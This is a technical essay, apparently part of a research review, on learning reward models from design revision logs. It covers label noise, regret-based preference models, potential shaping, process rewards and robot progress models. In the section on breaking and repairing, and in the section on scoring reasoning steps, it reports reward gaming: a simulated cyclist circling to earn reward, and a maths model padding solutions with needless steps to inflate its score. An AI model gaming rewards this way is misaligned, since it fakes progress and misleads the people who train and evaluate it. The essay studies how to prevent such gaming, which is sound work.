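We also assumed that the walk drifts upward at a constant rate. In the data from Li and colleagues, screens moved away from finished work during the first quarter of the edits. If we change the mean gain to −0.1 for that period, the later of two versions is better 46% of the time when they are neighbours, and only 16% of the time when they are 100 steps apart. Pairing versions that are further apart would then make the labels worse.

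### When a design returns to an earlier state

Suppose a designer starts with screen A, tries B, goes back to A, and then makes C. The designer has looked at both A and B and chosen A.

Labelling each step with "later is better" gives $B \succ A$, then $A \succ B$, then $C \succ A$. If $d$ is the score of A minus the score of B, the first two labels contribute

$$-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$$

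to the loss. This is smallest at $d = 0$, so A and B tie, and the designer's rejection of B disappears. Adding pairs of versions that are not neighbours doesn't help. The first A still loses to B and the second still beats it.

Xie and colleagues used the rule that the final version beats every earlier one for one of their reward models. Here that rule gives $C \succ A$, $C \succ B$ and $C \succ A$ again, and it never compares A with B. A loses twice and B only once. If each screen has its own score and all three scores start equal, the first update lowers A's score twice as much as B's, so the learner ranks B, which the designer rejected, above A, which the designer kept. Removing duplicate screens first would leave A and B tied.

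If the designer stops after returning to A, the same rule does better. One of its labels compares A with itself and has no effect, because the margin is always zero. The other is $A \succ B$, which matches the designer's decision.

Longer detours lead to the same tie. If a designer spends 40 steps building a map, dislikes it, and restores the old screen in one step, 40 labels each favour a newer version over the one before it, and one label favours the old screen over the last version of the map. If every version has its own score, the best fit still gives them all the same score. At that fit, the label a version wins must push its score up as strongly as the label it loses pushes it down, which makes the score gaps between successive versions around the loop equal. The gaps must also sum to zero, so each one is zero. The single restoring label offsets the other 40, but if a clean-up script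 deletes undo operations, nothing offsets them.

For DPO, there is a more general version of this cancellation. At the start of training the generator is identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight. In the first update over a complete history, each intermediate version counts once as a winner and once as a loser. Leaving out the constant $\beta$, the sum is

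$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[\nabla\log\pi(S_{i+1}) - \nabla\log\pi(S_i)\big] = \tfrac12\big[\nabla\log\pi(S_n) - \nabla\log\pi(S_0)\big]$$

where $\nabla\log\pi(S)$ is the change in parameters that most quickly makes version $S$ more likely. The right-hand side is the update from the single pair $S_n \succ S_0$. Hundreds of step-level pairs initially push the model in the same direction as one comparison of the finished screen with the draft. Later updates do differ, since the margins are no longer equal.

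The same arithmetic gives the weight a learner assigns to an individual feature. Fitted only to the steps that add or remove one instance of the feature, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a weight of $\log(a/b)$, where $a$ is the number of additions and $b$ the number of removals. Overlapping boxes often appear midway through a rearrangement and disappear when it is complete, so $a = b$ for these overlaps and their weight is zero, which means the learner does not penalize a fault that the designer always fixes.

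By contrast, screens tend to accumulate elements. If a designer adds ten and deletes five, each extra element gets a weight of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, even if several are clutter. The average RARE screen gained about five elements, so a model trained on time order could easily learn that fuller screens are better.

### Errors that depend on the content

Random label flips shrink the score gaps without changing which features count as good, but errors that favour a particular feature can change both. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared the two kinds of error in simulations where the true score was a weighted sum of features. They flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference, and measured the angle between the learned and true weights.

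DPO's weights were off by an average of 22 degrees with random flips and 34 degrees with feature-dependent flips. The two simulations also used differently distributed features, but that explains little of the gap, because training on the correct labels gave an error of about 9 degrees in both. Correcting for a known flip rate brought the weights closer to the right size but left the 22- and 34-degree errors essentially unchanged.

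In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tested both kinds of error by training a real language model on comparisons of chatbot replies. Their patterned flips favoured shorter replies. Once these flips reached 20%, a method designed for noisy labels ordered fewer test pairs correctly than plain DPO.

Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when flip rates vary from pair to pair, with the average rate replacing $\varepsilon$. That seems safe only if the variation is unrelated to the content. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, feature-dependent flips left DPO's weights 12 degrees further off than feature-independent flips with the same average rate.

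It can also matter whether the errors fall on close pairs or clear ones. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller reward model reversed 40% of its judgements on test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins reversed 23%. This may be a problem for step-level labels, which mostly compare close pairs. A revision history is likely to be less harmful than the experiment, though, because time order would get roughly half of the close pairs right, whereas Wu made all of the swapped labels wrong.

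Uneven error rates can reverse a ranking even when most labels for every pair are correct. Xing gives a three-item example, and the one here is similar but uses round numbers. Of three screens, A is the best, followed by B and then C. A's strengths are hard to notice, so it wins only 52.5% of its comparisons with each of the others. B's advantage over C is obvious, and B wins 62% of their comparisons. If all three pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the screens by the sum of their win rates. A gets $0.525 + 0.525 = 1.05$ and B gets $0.475 + 0.62 = 1.095$, so B comes first. More data of the same kind would only increase the model's statistical confidence in the wrong order.

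Ordinary preference data already has some of this unevenness. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes more disagreement on complex or ambiguous requests. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a flip rate for each pair instead of using a single rate, and bases the estimate partly on reply length, since long replies are harder to judge.

Many of the label errors in revision histories are probably systematic, because they come from the way people work. Treating the later version as the better one gives false labels when a designer spreads several candidate buttons across a screen, moves one box on top of another during a swap, or adds an element before sizing it. Each habit produces recognisable layouts, so a model can learn to reward the features those layouts share.

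The errors also come in runs. A single design decision may take about 25 log entries, and if it turns out badly, most of those entries may carry false labels for the same reason. By that estimate, an average session contains about 35 separate judgements rather than 889. The formulas for how much data a learner needs treat every label as independent evidence, so they would greatly overstate how much it can learn from such a log.

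Collecting more sessions helps with random errors, because the mistakes differ between sessions and average out. It helps much less if the designers share a habit. RARE came from four professionals working in the same program. If all four put candidates on the canvas before deleting the ones they disliked, their logs would all contain the same false labels.

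## What a person means by approving or rejecting one step

Even if a careful designer labelled every edit by hand, the labels could still mislead a learner. Suppose the dating screen has become so cluttered that the designer deletes everything and starts again. If asked whether the empty canvas improves on the cluttered screen, the designer could honestly say no, because an empty screen is useless, or yes, because deleting everything was the right move. The label doesn't show whether the designer was judging the screen or the decision to clear it. A reverted experiment is ambiguous in the same way, since a version can look worse and still have been worth trying.

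### Two ways to judge a move

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, has a formula for each kind of answer. Treat each version as a state $s_t$ and each edit as a move that earns a reward $r_t$. Take two runs of edits of equal length, $A$ and $B$. The summed-reward model assumes that people compare what each run has earned so far:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_A r_t - \sum_B r_t\Big)$$

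Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that nearly all recent work makes this assumption. They propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far a run falls short of the best possible moves. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that anyone could still collect from state $s$ onwards. If the result of every move is certain, as it is for an edit, then

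$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_A r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big], \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big)$$

Suppose the cluttered screen's appearance is rated out of ten, and the reward for an edit is the change in that rating. The screen is now rated 4. Tidying a margin would raise it to 5, but the layout is so poor that further tidying could only bring it to 6. Clearing the canvas would drop it to 0, and a rebuild could then bring it to 9. There is just enough time left to rebuild, so tidying now would rule out a rebuild.

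| Edit | Reward now | Best reward still to come | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the margin | +1 | +1 | 2 | 3 |
| Clear the canvas | −4 | +9 | 5 | 0 |

The summed-reward model favours tidying by 5 and predicts that 99% of people would prefer it, whereas the regret model favours clearing by 3 and predicts that 95% would prefer that. If designers judge by regret and the learner assumes summed reward, the learner will infer that an empty canvas looks better than a tidy screen. Someone correcting a robot arm similarly has to choose whether to judge how the arm moves now or where it ends up.

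The two models agree if people compare complete sessions. Both sessions start from the same draft, so $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ cancels, and no reward is left at the end. Under either model, people then compare a total of 5 with a total of 2. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, base their method on comparisons of whole runs partly to avoid assuming the wrong model.

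Regret also distinguishes between edits only if time or effort matters to the designer. If undoing an edit takes no effort and the designer has unlimited time, the best reachable screen is the same from every version. Every edit then has a regret of zero, and the model predicts that approval and rejection are equally likely. Real designers do run out of patience, but the learner would also have to guess how much an extra minute matters to them.

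### Which model fits people better

Knox and colleagues tested both models on a simple driving game. A delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 map, losing 1 point for each ordinary square and 2 for brick. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules by playing, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

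Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did. Its average loss on held-out answers was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses are equivalent to giving the recorded answer a probability of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50, so neither model predicted single answers well. A more direct test, which used pairs with the same gap in points, showed that people paid attention to where a path led. They tended to choose the path that left the van better placed for the rest of the trip, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

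The choice of model mattered most when there was little data. With batches of roughly 18 to 90 answers, rewards fitted under the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under the summed-reward model. With about 180 answers or more, both always did. But Knox and colleagues had collected a second set of pairs specifically to improve the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

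It's harder to say how designers would judge. The drivers knew the scoring rules and could see the destination on the map. Judging by regret requires people to recognise a good move, and Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true where people lack expertise. A professional can probably recognise good moves in their own edits, but a crowd worker looking at a stranger's half-cleared canvas probably can't, and might judge it by how it looks instead.

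### What unlimited answers could reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked what a learner could infer under each preference model if it had unlimited answers about every possible pair. They call a model identifiable if those answers always determine a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. They proved that the regret model is identifiable and that the summed-reward model can fail to be identifiable in three situations.

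If people's answers are perfectly consistent, they reveal which outcomes people prefer but not by how much. Suppose a safe option is worth nothing and a gamble wins a prize half the time and loses 10 points otherwise. Someone who judges by summed reward always prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. Their answers are the same in both cases, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. Some inconsistency in the answers helps because it shows how large the differences are.

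Summed reward can also fail when a task has no fixed length, as with editing. Adding a constant to the reward for every edit raises the total for both runs in a pair equally, so the answer to each comparison stays the same. But a learner given a small penalty per edit will stop when the screen is finished, while one given a small bonus will keep editing forever.

The remaining failure concerns single moves, which step-level preferences compare. If people judge moves by summed reward, their judgement of a single move depends only on its immediate reward, so no number of these judgements can show how much weight people put on later rewards.

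The theorem assumes that people judge by regret, and a finite set of answers covers only a few of the possible pairs. In simulations on 100 random maps, where each model learned from answers generated by its own rule, the regret model still produced near-optimal driving more often at every dataset size.

### Teaching people to judge the way the learner assumes

If the model doesn't fit the people, one option is to change how the people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the same van game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some people on screen the summed reward or regret of each path. They trained others to work out one of these quantities themselves, and for a third group they changed only the question. The table gives the share of answers that matched each rule, for an untreated control group and for the people steered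 towards that rule.

| Method | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the quantity worked for both rules, but it requires knowing the true reward, which the learner is supposed to infer. Training people is more practical. It moved their preferences a long way towards summed reward and less far towards regret, partly because the control group was already much closer to regret. The regret training didn't carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because people in that group found it harder to concentrate.

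Rewording the question is the easiest change to make. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers about ten points towards summed reward, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect. Every row in the table except the first is based on only nine or ten people per group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded many participants for failing comprehension or attention checks, including 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment.

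People who followed a rule did not necessarily agree with it. On a seven-point scale of how often they agreed, those trained on regret averaged 6.3 and those trained on summed reward averaged 4.2. Following the rule also did not always help the learner, because less noisy answers add little when the question is uninformative. Training people towards summed reward made the learned driving worse than in the control group, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the identifiability problem.

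For designers, the equivalent would be to ask either "Does the screen look better now?" or "Was that a good edit?" and to record which question they answered. An ordinary edit log doesn't include answers to either question.

### Earning reward by breaking and repairing

A different problem arises when a learner adds up approvals. Suppose a designer gives a machine 1 point for straightening a crooked box but no penalty for knocking one crooked. The machine can earn 50 points by knocking a straight box crooked and straightening it again 50 times, which leaves the screen unchanged. Treating each later version as better than the one before would be worse, because knocking the box crooked would also count as an improvement.

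Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, note earlier findings that learners which treat people's praise as reward often fall into such loops too.

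The cure is to score a move by the change in some fixed measure of quality. Call the measure $\Phi$, the potential. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With $\gamma = 1$, a whole history earns

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[\Phi(S_{i+1}) - \Phi(S_i)\big] = \Phi(S_n) - \Phi(S_0)$$

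The intermediate versions cancel, as they did in DPO's first update, so the total is zero if the history returns to its starting point. For example, knocking the box crooked might lose 2 points, and straightening it would regain them. Wiewiora (2003) compares the potential to a landscape over the states, where a round trip can't gain height.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a bonus to a task's own reward never changes which behaviour is best, and that no other kind of bonus that depends on the move can guarantee this for every task. When $\gamma = 1$ and every session ends in the same "finished" state, the ranking of routes stays the same because every route there from a given draft collects the same total bonus. If the potential is instead the learner's only source of reward, the rewards add up to the overall improvement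 from draft to finished screen.

An ordinary reward model can supply the potential, as long as the learner's reward for each edit is the change in score. If the reward were the full score after each edit, the learner could collect 50 points by making ten edits that leave a screen's score at 5. The potential also has to stay fixed. If the designer decides halfway through that the screen should show a map, the same loop can start under one measure of quality and finish under another.

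Choosing the potential brings back the original ambiguity. If it measures how the screen looks now, clearing the canvas scores −4, and the learner has to wait for the rebuild to earn that back. A learner that plans the whole session can do so, but one that judges each edit separately will never clear anything. Klassen suggests approximating $V^*$, the best reward still to come, because using it exactly would make learning easy. Adding this potential to the immediate reward gives

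$$r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t) = -\text{regret}$$

When a person scores moves by regret, a learner can't gain points by going round in circles, because the best moves score zero and every other move scores below zero. Breaking a box and then repairing it scores zero at best, and below zero if edits take time.

### Approval relative to what the learner usually does

Under both models, a given move always deserves the same judgement. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback also depends on what the learner has been doing. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. In the first two runs, the dog either walked straight through the green squares, took a safe but slow route, or took the best route. In the third run, it always took the slow route, and the researchers compared the feedback people gave on the first step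 of that run.

On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the same step an average score of +9.8 if the dog had been behaving badly, −18.3 if it had already been taking the slow route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route. Individual scores varied widely, and the last two groups didn't differ reliably. But on average, people praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise.

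MacGlashan and colleagues model this feedback with the advantage function:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's current policy, its rule for choosing moves. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the learner makes move $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward if it follows $\pi$ from $s$ onward. Regret is the same difference with the sign reversed, $V - Q$, computed for the best possible policy instead of $\pi$.

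In the cluttered screen example, this can reverse a label. Suppose the learner finishes well after any first edit, so that tidying leads to a total of 2, clearing to 5, and scattering the boxes at random to −1. If the learner nearly always scatters boxes, tidying has an advantage of $2 - (-1) = 3$, and the designer approves it. Once the learner usually clears and rebuilds, tidying has an advantage of $2 - 5 = -3$, and the same designer rejects it. Pooling feedback on early and later models could therefore mix contradictory labels, even if the designer's taste never changed.

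COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, uses each piece of feedback $f$ to adjust the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ for the size of the update. Praise makes a move more likely and criticism makes it less likely. As the learner adopts a good move, its advantage shrinks towards zero, so the trainer can stop praising it without the learner forgetting it.

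Researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. An older method, TAMER, treats feedback as a fixed value to predict, and it learned only the three simpler behaviours. In one demonstration, a robot trained with TAMER had learned from many quick rewards to stay still near a ball. One more reward for staying lowered the value TAMER predicted for that action, and the robot drove off. One of the researchers did all the training, so the results don't show how well COACH would work with ordinary users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft.

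A learning algorithm often cannot determine which kind of feedback its trainer is giving. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, considered trainers who report a move's immediate reward, whether it was correct, or its advantage. They found that the original COACH can converge to poor behaviour because it ignores the discount factor. Their corrected version provably converges for all three kinds of feedback as long as the trainer sticks to one, so in some tasks learning doesn't require knowing what approval means.

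### Scoring reasoning steps by progress

Language models that solve maths problems in writing raise the same question about single steps. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers can use the scores to guide training or search. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a partial solution as the chance that it will end in the right answer:

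$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_{\le t})$$

where $x$ is the problem and $s_{\le t}$ the steps so far. To estimate it, a model can finish the solution many times from the same point. If 6 of 20 attempts succeed before a step and 11 of 20 succeed after it, the step has raised the chance from 0.30 to 0.55.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, score a step by this change of 0.25, which makes $q_t$ a potential. A model that writes a wrong step and then retracts it loses points and wins them back. They measure the change using a separate model, the prover, to finish the solutions. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, describes a score that combines this progress with the current model's own chance of success. In symbols,

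$$q^{\pi}_t + \alpha\,\big(q^{\mu}_t - q^{\mu}_{t-1}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\mu$ the prover and $\alpha$ the weight on progress.

The prover's success rate must differ between good and bad steps. A prover that can recover from any mistake will succeed about equally often after either, and one that always fails will have a success rate of zero after both. Setlur and colleagues proved that even a prover weaker than the model in training can help, provided it distinguishes steps and isn't too misaligned with that model. Compared with scoring only final answers, their verifiers were over 8% more accurate and made search 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. Reinforcement learning with these verifiers needed about a sixth as many samples.

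Rewarding the correctness of steps, instead of the change they make, has led a model to collect reward for needless steps, much as the cyclist did by riding in circles. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward made up of 40% average step correctness and 60% final verdict, and the model learned to split simple operations into needless sub-steps. A solution with a wrong final answer and three correct steps out of four earns $0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.30$ from the step component. Padding it to 15 correct steps out of 16 raises that to 0.375, although the answer is still wrong. This reward gave the worst test accuracy of the four compared.

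*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related fault, in which fluent reasoning gets high step scores even though it reaches a wrong answer. The proposed remedy is to adjust the scores according to whether the final answer was right, and to use them only to compare solutions. With this change, models solved more problems on the first try on several maths benchmarks.

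Another recent method needs no step labels. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, and shows that the log of the ratio between a step's probabilities under the two models recovers the step's optimal advantage. DPO uses the same ratio as its reward for a whole output. In practice the score is an approximation, because training never produces a perfectly optimal model.

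A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, but an interface has no answer key. The nearest equivalent of $q_t$ would be the chance that a designer who takes over version $S_t$ finishes with a screen they would accept. Estimating it the same way would mean giving each half-finished screen to 20 designers. A generator could replace the designers, but someone would still have to judge the screens it finished.

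## Using time order as a rough ranking

The cheapest remedy for false step-level labels keeps the rule that later is better, but applies it only to versions that are far apart. Later versions usually are better over long stretches, and the learner relies on a large number of pairs to average out the remaining errors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a minimum gap $k$, and admit a pair $(S_i, S_j)$ only if $j - i \ge k$.
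2. Sample about the same number of pairs from every session, so that the longest logs don't dominate.
3. Replace each version with a short segment, meaning a run of neighbouring versions, and train the reward model on the total score of each segment.
4. Ask designers to judge a few hundred pairs from sessions the model has not seen, and count how often the model agrees with them.

The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with the total for each segment in place of a single score.

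Comparing segments instead of single versions makes the label less sensitive to brief dips in quality. Suppose the three earlier versions deserve scores of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9, and the three later ones deserve 1.6, 0.4 and 1.7. The 0.4 version was recorded while the designer was halfway through swapping a button and a photo, so the button sits on top of the photo. Pairing that version alone with any earlier one would give a false label, but the segment totals, 3.1 and 3.7, are in the right order. The protection is only partial, because training on this pair of segments pushes up the scores of all three later versions, including the 0.4 one.

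The fourth step takes about 42 minutes for 200 judgements, at the rate of 4.8 rankings a minute in the study by Wu and colleagues. That many judgements can measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 6 percentage points. They also show how often the later version was better at each gap, which is the best basis for choosing $k$. Held-out pairs labelled by time order can't replace these judgements, because a model that had only learned to recognise late-stage screens would do well on those pairs.

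### What the gap trades away

Labels are usually more reliable when the two versions are further apart in the revision history. In the RARE+ averages, only the draft and the 25% mark are in the wrong order, so requiring a gap of at least half the history would leave six comparisons between stages, all in the right order. Some individual pairs would still be mislabeled.

A larger gap still leaves the learner with many pairs. A log of 889 edits contains about 312,000 pairs at least 100 steps apart and 120,000 at least 400 steps apart. These pairs overlap heavily, so they represent far fewer separate judgements.

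The main drawback of a large gap is that it leaves many versions out of the pairs. With a gap of 600 in the same log, versions 290 to 599 appear in no pair, and a session of 300 edits contributes nothing. Setting the gap as a fraction of each session would keep the short sessions. But once the gap exceeds half the history, the middle versions drop out, and every remaining version is either always labeled better or always labeled worse. The learner can then get most labels right by counting elements, since screens tend to gain them over time.

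Distant versions also differ in dozens of ways at once. A reward model trained on them may reliably reject a rough draft but be unable to choose between two positions for a button. However, the gap between versions can be too small. If a design decision takes about 25 log entries, two versions ten entries apart will often both be partway through the same decision.

In robotics, short gaps have worked well. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict the distance between two video frames as a fraction of the whole video, with a negative sign if the frames are in reverse order. It sampled a gap of $\Delta$ frames with probability proportional to $1/\Delta$. In an 889-step design log, this rule would draw 40% of its pairs from versions ten or fewer steps apart. With uniform sampling instead, simulated robots were worse at learning to push an object with a stick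 and to open a window, both of which need precise contact.

The videos came from scripted controllers, which presumably waste few movements, so even neighbouring frames were usually in the right order. In a design log, the same sampling would favour pairs whose labels are close to random. The right gap between paired items therefore depends on how steadily the recorded work improves. The model also had trouble with movements that go back and forth. If the same image appears both four steps and one step before the end, a model that looks at single frames learns to predict the average, 2.5. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model several recent frames so that it can distinguish the two cases.

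### Learning from someone who is still learning

Time-based rankings became prominent in reward learning through work on poor demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers a reward that makes the demonstrator's behaviour seem nearly optimal, which limits how far a learner can surpass the demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which instead uses the segment loss above to fit a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. It then trains a new agent to maximise that reward.

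Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated robots that have to run forward. The demonstrations came from an agent in training, which produced one complete run after every five updates. They kept only the worst runs, drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step segments, and ranked the runs either by their true scores or by the order in which the agent had produced them. The table shows the distance each robot travelled.

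| Robot | Runs used | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper | Worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper | Worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper | Worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant | Worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
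| Ant | Worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Agents trained on time order outperformed the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings, and outperformed agents trained on the true ranking in four. The exception to the first result was Ant with 40 runs, where agents trained on either ranking travelled much less far than the best demonstration, so wrong labels can't fully explain the failure.

Brown and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the ranking of the nine worst Hopper runs, which form 36 pairs, by swapping neighbours at random. T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. The random-walk model gives roughly that error rate for versions 100 steps apart. Swapping neighbours mostly misorders runs of similar quality, so arbitrary errors in 15% of pairs would probably do more damage. But the errors do come in groups, as they do in design logs, because one wrong pair mislabels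 every segment drawn from those two runs.

Errors made by people had less predictable effects. Brown and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare recordings of eight Atari games and took the most common of six answers for each pair. Between 58.6% and 88.1% of the resulting labels were right, depending on the game. The trained agents beat the best demonstration in five games, compared with seven when the ranking was correct. Label accuracy alone doesn't predict success, since the agent beat the best demonstration in *Beam Rider* with 63% of labels correct but not in *Pong* with 80%.

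Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, drew on the improvement itself. An observer watches another agent's successive policies, assumes that they improve over time, and infers the reward the agent is pursuing. Their methods build on entropy-regularised policy iteration, in which each new policy favours the moves that had the highest value under the old one but keeps some randomness:

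$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the amount of randomness. If the agent follows this rule, its new choices show how it valued each move before the update. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) models the agent's updates more generally and looks for a reward that explains each change in its parameters.

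In all three studies, the agent's skill improves from one attempt to the next. A designer's skill barely changes in eight minutes, while the screen passes through unfinished states that no one would count as attempts. A trainee's finished screens, ordered over several months, would match T-REX more closely than the versions in one Figma log.

### Using video time as a progress label

Robot videos are a better comparison, because they record one piece of work from start to finish. A progress model uses video of a robot to estimate how much of a task is complete, from 0 to 1. The simplest label for frame $t$ of a successful video with $T$ frames is $t/T$. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common automatic way to label progress. It needs no annotators, but the label keeps rising even when the robot stalls, retries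 or undoes its own work.

Time can also be misleading when nothing goes wrong. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, found that a fully flattened T-shirt could get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, because some shirts take much longer to flatten than others. They had annotators mark where each stage of folding began and ended, then gave each stage a fixed share of the scale:

$$y_t = P_{m-1} + \bar\alpha_m\,\frac{t - s_m}{e_m - s_m}$$

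Stage $m$ runs from frame $s_m$ to frame $e_m$, $\bar\alpha_m$ is the average share of the video it takes up, and $P_{m-1}$ is the total share of the stages before it. Suppose adding elements to a screen takes 60% of an average design session and tidying takes 40%. A version halfway through the tidying gets $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, whether adding the elements took 100 edits or 700.

Chen and colleagues had their model sort 36 robot attempts at folding into successes, partial successes and failures. It got 35 right, compared with 27 for ReWiND, an earlier model that labels frames by their position in the video. Both models train with rewinding, which plays sections of a demonstration backwards to give the model examples of falling progress. Without rewinding, Chen and colleagues' model got 30 right. On human demonstrations, though, removing rewinding slightly reduced the error, from 0.009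 to 0.008, so testing only on successful videos would have made it look unnecessary.

The progress scores also helped the robot learn to fold. Chen and colleagues gave more weight to parts of demonstrations where their model predicted progress, and the robot folded a crumpled shirt in 8 of 12 trials. It succeeded in 3 trials with ReWiND's scores and in none with ordinary imitation. *SARM2* (2026) reduces the annotation needed for new tasks by replacing task-specific stages with 21 basic actions shared across tasks.

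Stages solve only part of the problem, because labels still rise with time within each stage. A failed attempt that starts and ends inside one stage is therefore labeled as progress. Chen and colleagues avoided the worst cases by discarding demonstrations with serious mistakes. The same filter could remove most sessions from design logs.

### Dropped objects, retries and stalls

Other researchers change the labels when something goes wrong. *Grana* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has completed six of nine subtasks when it loses a screw. For the next 19 seconds it fetches a drill, takes it to the empty hole, puts the drill back and reaches towards the screw. A label based on elapsed time would rise throughout. *Grana* keeps credit for the six finished subtasks and sets progress on the seventh to zero until the robot starts to recover. Overall progress reaches 7/9 once the screw is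 in.

A later failure can also undo something the robot has already finished. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) therefore distinguishes full credit, temporary credit for an attempt, and credit that a later failure takes away. Temporary credit would suit a photo that a designer adds and soon deletes, but someone has to decide which credits to take away. In this method, a vision-language model proposes the labels and people check them.

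General-purpose progress models can recognise obvious failures. In examples from *Robometer* (2026), predicted progress falls sharply after a robot drops or spills something, and levels off or wavers when the robot stalls. Small mistakes seem harder to detect. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Robometer on four tasks in which operators sometimes had to correct a poor grasp or a misaligned block. On clean successful videos, its scores correlated with time order at 0.994, the highest of any model tested. Yet it scored the moment before a mistake above the moment of the retry in only 8.6% of comparisons.

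Qin and colleagues' own model, ReTVL, needs one extra mark per retry, placed when the operator starts to correct the mistake. Away from these marks, it learns from $t/T$. Around each mark, it learns from preference pairs in which frames shortly before and after the retry are preferred to frames close to it. ReTVL ordered 74% of the before-and-during comparisons correctly. When Qin and colleagues wrote a dip into the numerical labels instead of using pairs, the model ordered only 49% of them correctly. ReTVL's correlation with time order was still 0.987. Weighting demonstrations by ReTVL's scores raised the robots' average success rate from 41% to 80%, compared with 63% for scores from a model trained on progress alone.

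Qin and colleagues assume that quality falls before a correction and recovers afterwards, but they acknowledge that exploratory retries and failed corrections may not follow this pattern. Design histories may fit it less well, because designers explore often and an alternative they reject may be only slightly worse than the one they keep.

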